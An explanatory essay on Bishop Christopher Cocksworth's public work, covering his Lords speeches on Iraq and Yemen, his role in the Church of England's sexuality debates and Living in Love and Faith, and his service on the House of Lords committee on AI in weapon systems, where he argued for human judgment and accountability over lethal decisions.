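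The speech is his most practical. He asked for security that did not rely on Shia militias and for a fair share of aid for minorities, about half of whose houses had been damaged or destroyed. He wanted Iraq to change how schoolbooks described minorities and to drop a proposal to register children as Muslims if either parent converted to Islam. But the loss of trust had struck him most on his visits. Iraq's leaders made him good promises, but the minorities he met doubted that the leaders would keep them. Some Christians felt betrayed by Muslim neighbours of many years, though he also mentioned the young Muslims who had put up the cross on the church for the Mosul Mass.

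In December 2018, Cocksworth spoke in a debate on reconciliation in foreign policy led by Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury. He supported Welby's proposal for a joint reconciliation unit at the heart of government. He argued that a country that fights in a war is partly responsible for the suffering it causes, whether or not it was right to fight, and so must help repair the damage. He also criticised British policy on Yemen, saying that since 2015 Britain had given the country more than £570 million in aid while selling an estimated £4.6 billion of arms to Saudi Arabia, which was bombing it (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Coventry speaks on peacebuilding and reconciliation*, 2018). He added that drought and rising seas were making conflicts worse, as in Nigeria, where extremists exploited disputes between farmers and herders.

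In all these speeches Cocksworth told ministers that helping others would also serve Britain's interests. That is often true, and sensible to tell a government, but it makes the moral argument look easier than it is. Ending arms sales to Saudi Arabia, for example, would have lost Britain money and jobs, at least at first. He came closest to admitting this when he said that a foreign policy built on reconciliation would need courage. Ministers usually gave polite, general answers.

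### Doctrine by committee

For much of the 2010s Cocksworth chaired the Faith and Order Commission, which advises the Church of England on theology. It dates from 2010, and the two archbishops appoint its members, up to sixteen in all. It writes reports that bishops, the General Synod and parishes can use, but it has no power to settle doctrine. The Church of England's *Faith and Order Commission* lists reports from Cocksworth's time on subjects ranging from disagreement in the church (2016) to relations between Christians and Jews (2019).

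*Forgiveness and Reconciliation in the Aftermath of Abuse* (2017) applied his Coventry themes to abuse, where they are much more dangerous. A child abused by a priest shares none of the guilt, though the idea that everyone shares it may help two nations after a war. Churches have also sometimes pressed victims to forgive. In his preface, Cocksworth said the report covered largely new ground because few writers had considered forgiveness, reconciliation and the effects of abuse together.

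The commission's most ambitious work was with the Methodist Church, which separated from the Church of England about 200 years ago. *Mission and Ministry in Covenant* (2017), by theologians from both churches, proposed letting the clergy of each serve in the other. The Methodists would accept bishops in the historic succession that Anglicans claim. In return, the Church of England would let existing Methodist ministers preside at the Eucharist even though no such bishop had ordained them. Many Catholic Anglicans consider ordination by a bishop essential. The Church Times reported in 2019 that the theologians thought Anglicans could gladly bear a "temporary anomaly", since new Methodist ministers would eventually replace the old ones. Cocksworth told the Synod that the two churches had reached a crossroads.

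### Living in Love and Faith

In 2017 the Synod refused to "take note" of a bishops' statement on sexuality, and the archbishops called for a "radical new Christian inclusion". This led to Living in Love and Faith, a study of identity, sexuality, relationships and marriage, as Psephizo's *(How) should we engage with Living in Love and Faith?* explains. Cocksworth chaired the group that co-ordinated the study from 2017 until November 2020, when the results appeared as a book of about 420 pages, a study booklet and a series of videos.

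The group's job was to help people learn before decisions were made. About 40 people with conflicting beliefs wrote, argued and prayed together. In *A deep listening has taken place in each of us* (2020), Cocksworth said the work was really difficult most of the time and had taught him about his own ignorance, prejudices and use of power. He singled out three colleagues, one trans, one gay and one straight, through whom he had "heard the gospel", and he worried about the toll on them. Earlier that year he had promised the Synod that the process would end, the Church Times reported.

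### His position on marriage

Cocksworth believes that marriage is the union of a man and a woman. In June 2013 he voted for an amendment that would have stopped the bill to introduce same-sex marriage in England and Wales. Church in Parliament records that nine bishops supported the amendment, five attended but abstained, and none opposed it. The Lords rejected it by 390 votes to 148.

In January 2023 the bishops proposed prayers for same-sex couples, with no change to the doctrine of marriage. They also apologised to LGBTQI+ people, saying "We have not loved you as God loves you". Cocksworth gave his own view in *Letter from Bishop Christopher regarding LLF* (2023), which he sent to his clergy without first showing it to colleagues. He was "not persuaded" by the arguments for extending marriage, but he thought that committed same-sex relationships contained real goods, which the church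 should acknowledge and "in some way" affirm. He also thought it right to give thanks in prayer for a couple's love and care. He called the proposals a "differentiated consensus", a term he took from Pope Benedict. It means that people agree on enough to act together while still disagreeing about the rest.

Ten days later he and 13 other bishops, some evangelical and some Catholic, issued a nine-page defence of the traditional doctrine. Sugden's *14 CofE Bishops Affirm CofE Doctrine of Marriage* (2023) reproduces most of it. The bishops say that the modern view of marriage as lifelong companionship makes it hard to see why anyone should exclude same-sex couples. They think marriage is also a sign of four things: the goodness of God's creation of male and female, the need of the sexes for each other, the union of Christ with the church, and the creation of new life. In their view, each depends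 on the difference between the sexes, so a union without it could be faithful and loving but not a marriage. They add that the church has much to repent of in its treatment of LGBTQI+ people and has often idolised marriage.

Many Anglicans disagree, including other bishops. In the Diocese of Worcester's *Living in Love and Faith a letter from our bishops*, the two bishops wrote that people do not choose their sexuality and all should be able to express it in loving, committed relationships. They wanted same-sex couples to be able to marry in church and believed this was consistent with the Bible. The Bishop of Bristol thought the church should eventually offer such marriages, according to the Diocese of Bristol's *Living in Love and Faith*. In Church Times' *Letters to the editor* (2023), the Dean of Canterbury and 27 other deans generally welcomed the prayers and said that many of them yearned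 to offer "equal marriage services".

Supporters of same-sex marriage can also answer the 14 bishops from the bishops' own premises. The church marries couples who are too old to have children, so a marriage can evidently be a true sign without producing new life. The bishops call marriage "normatively" procreative to allow for such exceptions, but they then need a further reason to exclude same-sex couples. They also say that single people can live out the interdependence of the sexes through friendship, and if so, gay couples can too. The comparison of marriage to Christ and the church is harder to answer this way, because in Ephesians Paul makes it about a husband and a wife. The dispute then depends on whether the comparison requires a difference of sex or only faithful, self-giving love.

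Many people find the argument about harm the strongest. Jayne Ozanne, a campaigner for LGBT equality, complained in a comment on Thinking Anglicans' *Opinion* (2023) that Cocksworth listed many questions for the church but none about how its teaching affected people's lives. Another reader noted that he asked how to respect the consciences of clergy who could not use the prayers, but not those of clergy who wanted to conduct gay weddings and could not.

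### Why he abstained

The proposals came to the General Synod in February 2023. The motion began by asking the Synod to "lament and repent" of the church's failure to welcome LGBTQI+ people, according to the Church of England's *Business Done at 7.10 PM on Wednesday 8th February 2023* (2023). The Diocese of Liverpool's *DS2304 Report General Synod Feb 2023* (2023) reports that the bishops passed it by 36 votes to 4, the clergy by 111 to 85 and the laity by 103 to 92. Cocksworth and Philip North, the Bishop of Blackburn, abstained.

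Although the 14 bishops shared a doctrine, they split over the motion on same-sex blessings. Premier Christian News' *How each Church of England bishop voted on same-sex blessings proposals* (2023) lists seven of them as voting for it, four as voting against it, and Cocksworth as abstaining. The other two are not listed.

Two and a half weeks earlier he had told his clergy that the proposals were a good basis for a "generous space". The likeliest explanation for his abstention is in an essay he published later that month in The Living Church. David Baker, a conservative critic, quotes it in Christian Today's *Bishop Cocksworth's startling admissions*. Cocksworth wrote that the bishops had not given the prayers the care they needed, and that different bishops had "different understandings of what was being provided". They had also put off the guidance on how clergy should use the prayers.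 Mission Ipswich East Church's *Can the House of Bishops survive?*, by another conservative, reproduces his list of unanswered questions, including whether the prayers were consistent with the church's doctrine, what they implied about sex outside marriage, and whether gay clergy could enter civil marriages. He had good reason not to vote for the proposals while he did not know the answers, but he could hardly vote against them when he had just defended them to his clergy.

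The essay pleased few people. Baker thought it proved that the two sides were irreconcilable and should separate, while a more liberal reader at Thinking Anglicans accused Cocksworth of losing his nerve. But he had asked good questions. The bishops commended the prayers for use in regular services from 17 December 2023, after he had left Coventry. When they later formally ended the process, they still planned to explore what legal changes would allow clergy to enter same-sex marriages, according to the Church of England's *House of Bishops shares letter to the Church*.

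### Windsor

In June 2023 the King approved Cocksworth's appointment as Dean of Windsor. Cocksworth said in Coventry Cathedral's *The Right Reverend Dr Christopher Cocksworth to be appointed the Dean* (2023) that he had not expected to leave Coventry before he retired from full-time ministry.

St George's Chapel belongs to the Church of England but answers directly to the monarch. The words "Free Chapel" in its formal title mean that no bishop controls it. The Dean leads its worship and governs it with a small group of canons. He has no diocese, but he takes part in some of the country's most public services. Cocksworth's predecessor, David Conner, held the post for 25 years and officiated with the Archbishop of Canterbury at Prince Philip's funeral, according to Church Times' *Dr Cocksworth to leave Coventry to be Dean of Windsor* (2023). The chapel is also home to the Order of the Garter,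 England's oldest order of chivalry, whose members attend a service there each June.

Cocksworth had his farewell service at Coventry Cathedral on 4 November 2023. Two days later the King formally granted him the deanery, according to The Gazette's *Crown Office* (2023). He left the House of Lords the same day, because his seat had depended on his being a diocesan bishop.

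## Why does he want human control over weapons that use AI?

Cocksworth was one of 14 members of a House of Lords committee that studied AI in weapon systems in 2023. He argues that only people can judge whether to kill someone and answer for the decision, so nobody should leave it to a machine. He bases this on the biblical teaching that God made human beings in his own image, though parts of the argument don't depend on it.

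### The committee and its report

The Lords set up the AI in Weapon Systems Committee in January 2023, at the suggestion of the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. It heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to *Proceed with caution* (2023) by the campaign group Drone Wars UK. The group also observed that the committee's members all came from the political and military establishment. They included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Lord Houghton, a former head of the armed forces.

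According to UK Parliament, Cocksworth served on the committee from 31 January to 6 November 2023, the day he left the Lords for Windsor. He therefore took part in nearly all of the inquiry but had left by the time the committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December.

An autonomous weapon system is, roughly, a weapon that can select or attack targets with little or no human intervention. There is no agreed definition, and the committee was surprised that Britain did not have its own. UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023) summarises the committee's main proposals, and the UK Government's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) responds to each.

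| The committee's recommendation | The government's reply, February 2024 |
|---|---|
| Define "fully" autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets with lethal force without an operator, and "partially" autonomous ones as those that make some of these decisions | Refused, because campaigners could use a definition as the starting point for a ban |
| Keep human control at every stage of a weapon's life, especially in selecting and attacking targets | Agreed, but the type and timing of human involvement will depend on the context |
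| Build in enough control that a human is always accountable, since accountability cannot pass to a machine | Agreed |
| Seek a swift international agreement that prohibits weapons unable to comply with humanitarian law, the law that limits conduct in war | Declined to seek new law, because existing law is enough |
| Lead efforts to ban AI from nuclear command, control and communications | Promised human political control of nuclear weapons, but no ban on AI |

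The government explained "context" by saying that a battle at sea or a fast air-defence system, for example, might justify more autonomy than a crowded city would.

On 19 April 2024 the Lords debated the report. Cocksworth was there to listen, according to the Bishop of Newcastle's speech, reproduced in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Newcastle emphasises importance of caution and public endorsement* (2024). Lord Lisvane, who had chaired the committee, welcomed the government's promise of human control in its reply to the report, but regretted its refusal to define the weapons or seek a new agreement. The full debate, in Parallel Parliament (2024), shows that the government's position had changed little. The defence minister, the Earl of Minto, said that a swift agreement would be "a gift to our adversaries", who would use it to restrain Britain while ignoring it themselves.

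### What he asked the witnesses

On 25 May 2023 Cocksworth chaired the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee because Lisvane was away. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for that day begins with his question about "meaningful human control". The phrase means, roughly, that people understand a weapon well enough, and have enough power over it, to be responsible for what it does.

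He wanted to know whether operators would come to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. He admitted that he sometimes obeyed his car's satnav when he suspected it was wrong, and at other times ignored it because he had decided it was always wrong. He then asked how anyone could keep control of weapons that work so fast.

Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of artificial intelligence at Southampton, thought both problems were serious. He said it was irresponsible to make people take decisions alongside machines that decide in less than a second. People also get tired. Drone pilots, for example, let the machine decide while the risks are low, and are unprepared when the situation suddenly becomes dangerous. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a Dutch researcher on teams of humans and machines, was more hopeful about over-reliance. He thought operators would gradually learn when to trust a machine if it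 alerts them when it is uncertain or meets something absent from its training.

Cocksworth's questions on 29 June were more philosophical. Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations at Southampton, had distinguished between judging weapons by their outcomes and asking who makes the decisions. Cocksworth asked whether draft international articles that Britain had co-sponsored placed enough emphasis on who decides. The House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records Enemark's reply that the articles did require a human agent but were only an interpretation of existing law. He distrusted arguments from outcomes because, he said, they depend on predictions that are often too optimistic.

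Later in the session, Enemark and Houghton disagreed about proportionality, the rule that an attack must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to its military advantage. Houghton was willing to let machines assess it if someone could prove they did it properly. Enemark said nobody could, because it was impossible. Cocksworth then asked whether he meant impossible "a priori", on philosophical grounds alone.

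It was a good question, because engineers may overcome a technical obstacle but not a philosophical one. No one answered it directly at the time. The next witness talked about how badly people supervise machines, and Browne complained that anyone who approaches the subject through philosophy never gets an answer.

### Reckoning and judgment

Cocksworth gave his own answer in The Living Church's *AI — Not Made in the Image & Likeness of God*. The article most likely dates from 2024, because he wrote it after the committee reported and it comes before his piece on the November 2024 assisted dying vote in *Christopher Cocksworth*, The Living Church's list of his contributions. He says he already held this moral position when he joined the committee and that the evidence reinforced it.

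Cocksworth starts from Genesis 1:26, where God makes human beings in his image and likeness. He takes this to mean that people can reason and, at their best, judge wisely. Machines analyse data with algorithms, which he would prefer to call computation because the word "intelligence" encourages people to think that machines have human abilities, or better ones. They can then easily assume that a weapon is competent to decide who should die. He also thinks that projecting the features of God's image onto a machine is close to idolatry.

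He then borrows the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's distinction between "reckoning", the calculation that machines perform, and "judgment", the responsible assessment of a situation that people can make. Cocksworth says that judgment involves seeing the whole and includes empathy, mercy and the freedom "to do otherwise" than a program dictates. A machine might correctly calculate that a man with a rifle meets every criterion for a target, while a soldier might see that the man is about to surrender.

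Cocksworth found the distinction in the work of Nicole Kunkel, whose book he expected the following year and whose publisher dates it to 30 December 2024. In *An Ethical Evaluation of Lethal Functions in Autoregulative Weapons Systems*, Kunkel (2024) objects to the word "autonomy", much as Cocksworth objects to "intelligence", and proposes "autoregulation" instead. She goes further than Cocksworth and is a contingent pacifist, which usually means someone who thinks war could be justified in principle but hardly ever is in practice.

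The last step of his argument is that people who can judge must also answer for their judgments, to one another and ultimately to God. This responsibility is part of bearing God's image, so a person who passes a lethal decision to a machine is evading a human calling. Cocksworth calls this "a denial of humanity" and thinks it will deform those who do it. The people a weapon might kill also bear God's image, but he says much less about them.

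### Will these weapons serve peace?

Cocksworth would not accept a weapon just because a human controls it. He also asks three questions that he would ask of any weapon. They come from the Christian just war tradition, which goes back to Augustine in the fifth century.

He asks whether autonomous weapons will limit violence during a war, which they might if they are more accurate than the weapons they replace. He also asks whether they will help establish peace, an aim he considers the root of the tradition's teaching on when to go to war, and whether they will help or hinder a just and lasting peace after the fighting ends.

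He does not answer these questions, but the committee heard evidence on some of them. At the hearing on 20 April 2023, which Cocksworth attended, Kenneth Payne of King's College London described a war game in which both sides used teams of humans and machines. The conflict escalated quickly. Neither side knew how much the other had left to its machines, so each had a reason to strike first, according to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for that day. One game is weak evidence, but it suggests that more accurate weapons could still make war more likely.

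Civilian deaths can also make peace harder to reach afterwards. The Earl of Erroll told the Lords in 2024 that killing bystanders strengthens the resolve of insurgents and their families, though this is as true of bombs as of robots. A worry more specific to AI weapons is that former enemies may want someone to admit responsibility for the dead, which a machine cannot do. Cocksworth does not raise this, but it fits his work in Coventry and Dresden.

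### Can anyone control an autonomous weapon?

Lord Hamilton, a Conservative member of the committee, said on 25 May that human control of an autonomous weapon was a contradiction in terms. He preferred to talk about responsibility. A commander would be responsible for the whole system and would withdraw it if it went wrong.

Muffy Calder, a computer scientist at Glasgow, replied that autonomy comes in degrees. A weapon may automate one, several or all of its functions, and humans can control any that remain. This is true of most weapons, though Enemark warned in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that automating only some functions might still reduce human control to a morally unacceptable level. But Hamilton was nearly right about fully autonomous weapons as the committee later defined them. They need no intervention from an operator once activated, so humans have to exercise most of their control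 before activation.

Van Diggelen had already suggested a method, which he called prior control. A person thinks through what might happen on a mission and tells the machine what to do in each case. The machine then follows these instructions by itself. People make agreements of this kind with each other all the time. Planning ahead lets them think through decisions that the machine's speed would leave them no time to consider during the mission.

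This largely meets Cocksworth's demand for responsibility, because an identifiable person decides what the machine may do. Van Diggelen also thought that a machine should never make a moral decision that a human had not planned. But Cocksworth values the freedom to depart from a plan, and a planner who writes instructions in advance cannot show mercy to someone they never imagined. Baroness Hodgson, another member, made a similar point when she told van Diggelen that she did not see how anyone could put empathy into a machine's decisions.

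Much depends on how well the planner can foresee events. Phalanx, a gun that defends Royal Navy ships, can identify and fire at incoming missiles automatically, but its crew are on board and can see what is happening around them. Cocksworth accepts that control will mean different things for different weapons and settings, and his article does not clearly rule out a system like this.

A drone that searches a city for fighters is much harder to justify. Laura Nolan, a software engineer who has worked with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told the committee on 29 June that commanders cannot properly anticipate civilian harm if the weapon chooses the exact time, place and target. With only prior control, the commander would then be answerable for a decision he had little chance to make.

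One remedy is to instruct the machine not to fire when it meets something unexpected and cannot contact a human. Cocksworth would probably accept this, but it could badly weaken a country at war. Earl Attlee pointed out in the 2024 debate that both sides in Ukraine would jam the signals to each other's drones. Without a treaty to forbid it, he said, a country fighting for survival would have to let its drones choose their own targets, or else lose the war or suffer heavy casualties. Cocksworth does not answer this in his article. He could say that some ways of surviving are wrong, as Christians have often said about other weapons, but he would be asking people to accept a terrible loss for the sake of a principle.

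Ramchurn's point about tired and hurried people is a greater difficulty for Cocksworth, because it applies even when a human approves every attack. In the same debate, Hodgson cited reports that people using Lavender, an AI targeting system, in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each target. Someone was formally in control, but had very little time to see the whole situation. If Cocksworth is right about what judgment requires, a person who clicks "approve" on a machine's list may not be exercising it. His argument therefore implies that the person needs time, information and a real power to refuse, although he sets no minimum.

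### What if the machines get better?

Some of Cocksworth's claims are about what machines cannot do, and progress in AI may make them out of date. Many of the committee's witnesses made similar claims. According to Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions Lords told*, legal experts and software engineers told the committee that AI could not judge whether an attack was proportionate and probably never would be able to.

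Attlee gave a good example of the judgment they had in mind. A drone finds an enemy battalion with its armoured vehicles parked close together in the open, uncamouflaged, while the soldiers sit around campfires some distance away. An officer who has read that enemy morale is fragile would see that the soldiers have given up and should not be attacked. Attlee thought a drone might not see this. But an AI system with the same report and pictures might well reach the officer's conclusion, so it is risky to base a moral principle on the assumption that it won't.

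Payne had already changed his mind on a similar question, whether machines calculate in the way people do. He told the committee in April 2023 that a year earlier he would have said the two were very different. He had since read a paper reporting that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, understood other people's false beliefs about as well as a ten-year-old, and he now saw some overlap.

Cocksworth could reply that a machine that behaves exactly like a wise officer is still only reckoning. That may be true, but if reckoning leads to the same decisions, it is harder to see what an army loses by relying on it.

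Keith Dear, a former intelligence officer who worked for the technology company Fujitsu, pressed this point at the April hearing. He proposed testing people and machines in the same situations and comparing how often each attacked the wrong people or failed to attack the right ones. If the machines made fewer mistakes of both kinds, he thought it would be unethical not to delegate authority to them. He imagined a bereaved parent suing the Ministry of Defence for relying on a less reliable human.

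This is the best objection to Cocksworth's position, and it leaves him relying mainly on his claim about responsibility. However accurate a machine becomes, it cannot stand trial, feel remorse or owe anyone an explanation. Dear answered that the armed forces can hold people to account for delegating, as they already do when a soldier behaves badly. They would ask whether the commander had checked the machine's training data and understood its orders.

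But a soldier is responsible too. When a commander delegates a decision to him, he has to make his own judgment, and a court can punish him for it. If the commander delegates to a machine instead, only the commander and the people who built and approved it can answer for the result, and perhaps none of them decided that this particular man should die. Houghton, who did not oppose autonomous weapons, made a similar distinction when he told the April witnesses that nobody can delegate judgment to a machine in the normal sense. A commander can only authorise it to act, and keeps the legal responsibility.

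Cocksworth has a good reason to want a human to make the decision, even if a machine would be more accurate. It is less clear that this reason should outweigh many lives. If a machine would kill half as many civilians, the families of the civilians it would have spared would have a strong complaint against anyone who refused to use it.

A partial solution is to let machines veto attacks but not order them. A system that detected a child near the target could stop the attack, but only a person could decide to begin one. Armies would gain much of the accuracy that Dear wanted, and humans would remain responsible for killing. The danger that Cocksworth asked about on 25 May would remain, because an operator might treat the lack of a veto as permission to attack.

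### Without the theology

Readers who do not believe in God can accept more of this argument than the article's title suggests. In its reply, the British government agrees that accountability cannot pass to machines, without mentioning the image of God. Taniel Yusef, a Cambridge researcher and campaigner, reminded the committee that countries discussing these weapons at the UN had adopted the same principle in 2019. The practical warning about language does not depend on belief in God either, since people who think of a program as an intelligent colleague may trust it too readily.

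Cocksworth's claim that only humans can ever be responsible depends on his theology, because he bases it on how God made them. Someone who thinks responsibility depends on abilities such as understanding reasons and caring about other people has to allow that a machine might one day have them. That person can still oppose giving lethal decisions to machines that nobody can hold to account.

Nearly everyone accepts the principle of human responsibility, but they disagree about how much control it requires and whether to put that requirement into law. In its 2024 reply, the Conservative government promised meaningful human control but wanted neither a definition nor a new treaty. It lost office that July. Baroness Anderson, Labour's spokeswoman in the April debate, had also said that humans must always be accountable, but she was more sympathetic to the committee's view on definitions. She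 wanted Britain to seek a broad definition with its allies and suggested an agreed framework as an alternative.

The Conservative government did not want a treaty, but it did not block the talks that might lead to one. The UK Government reply records that Britain had recently joined other countries in giving a UN group of experts the new task of drawing up the elements of an international instrument on autonomous weapons by 2025. The countries told the group to do this "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.
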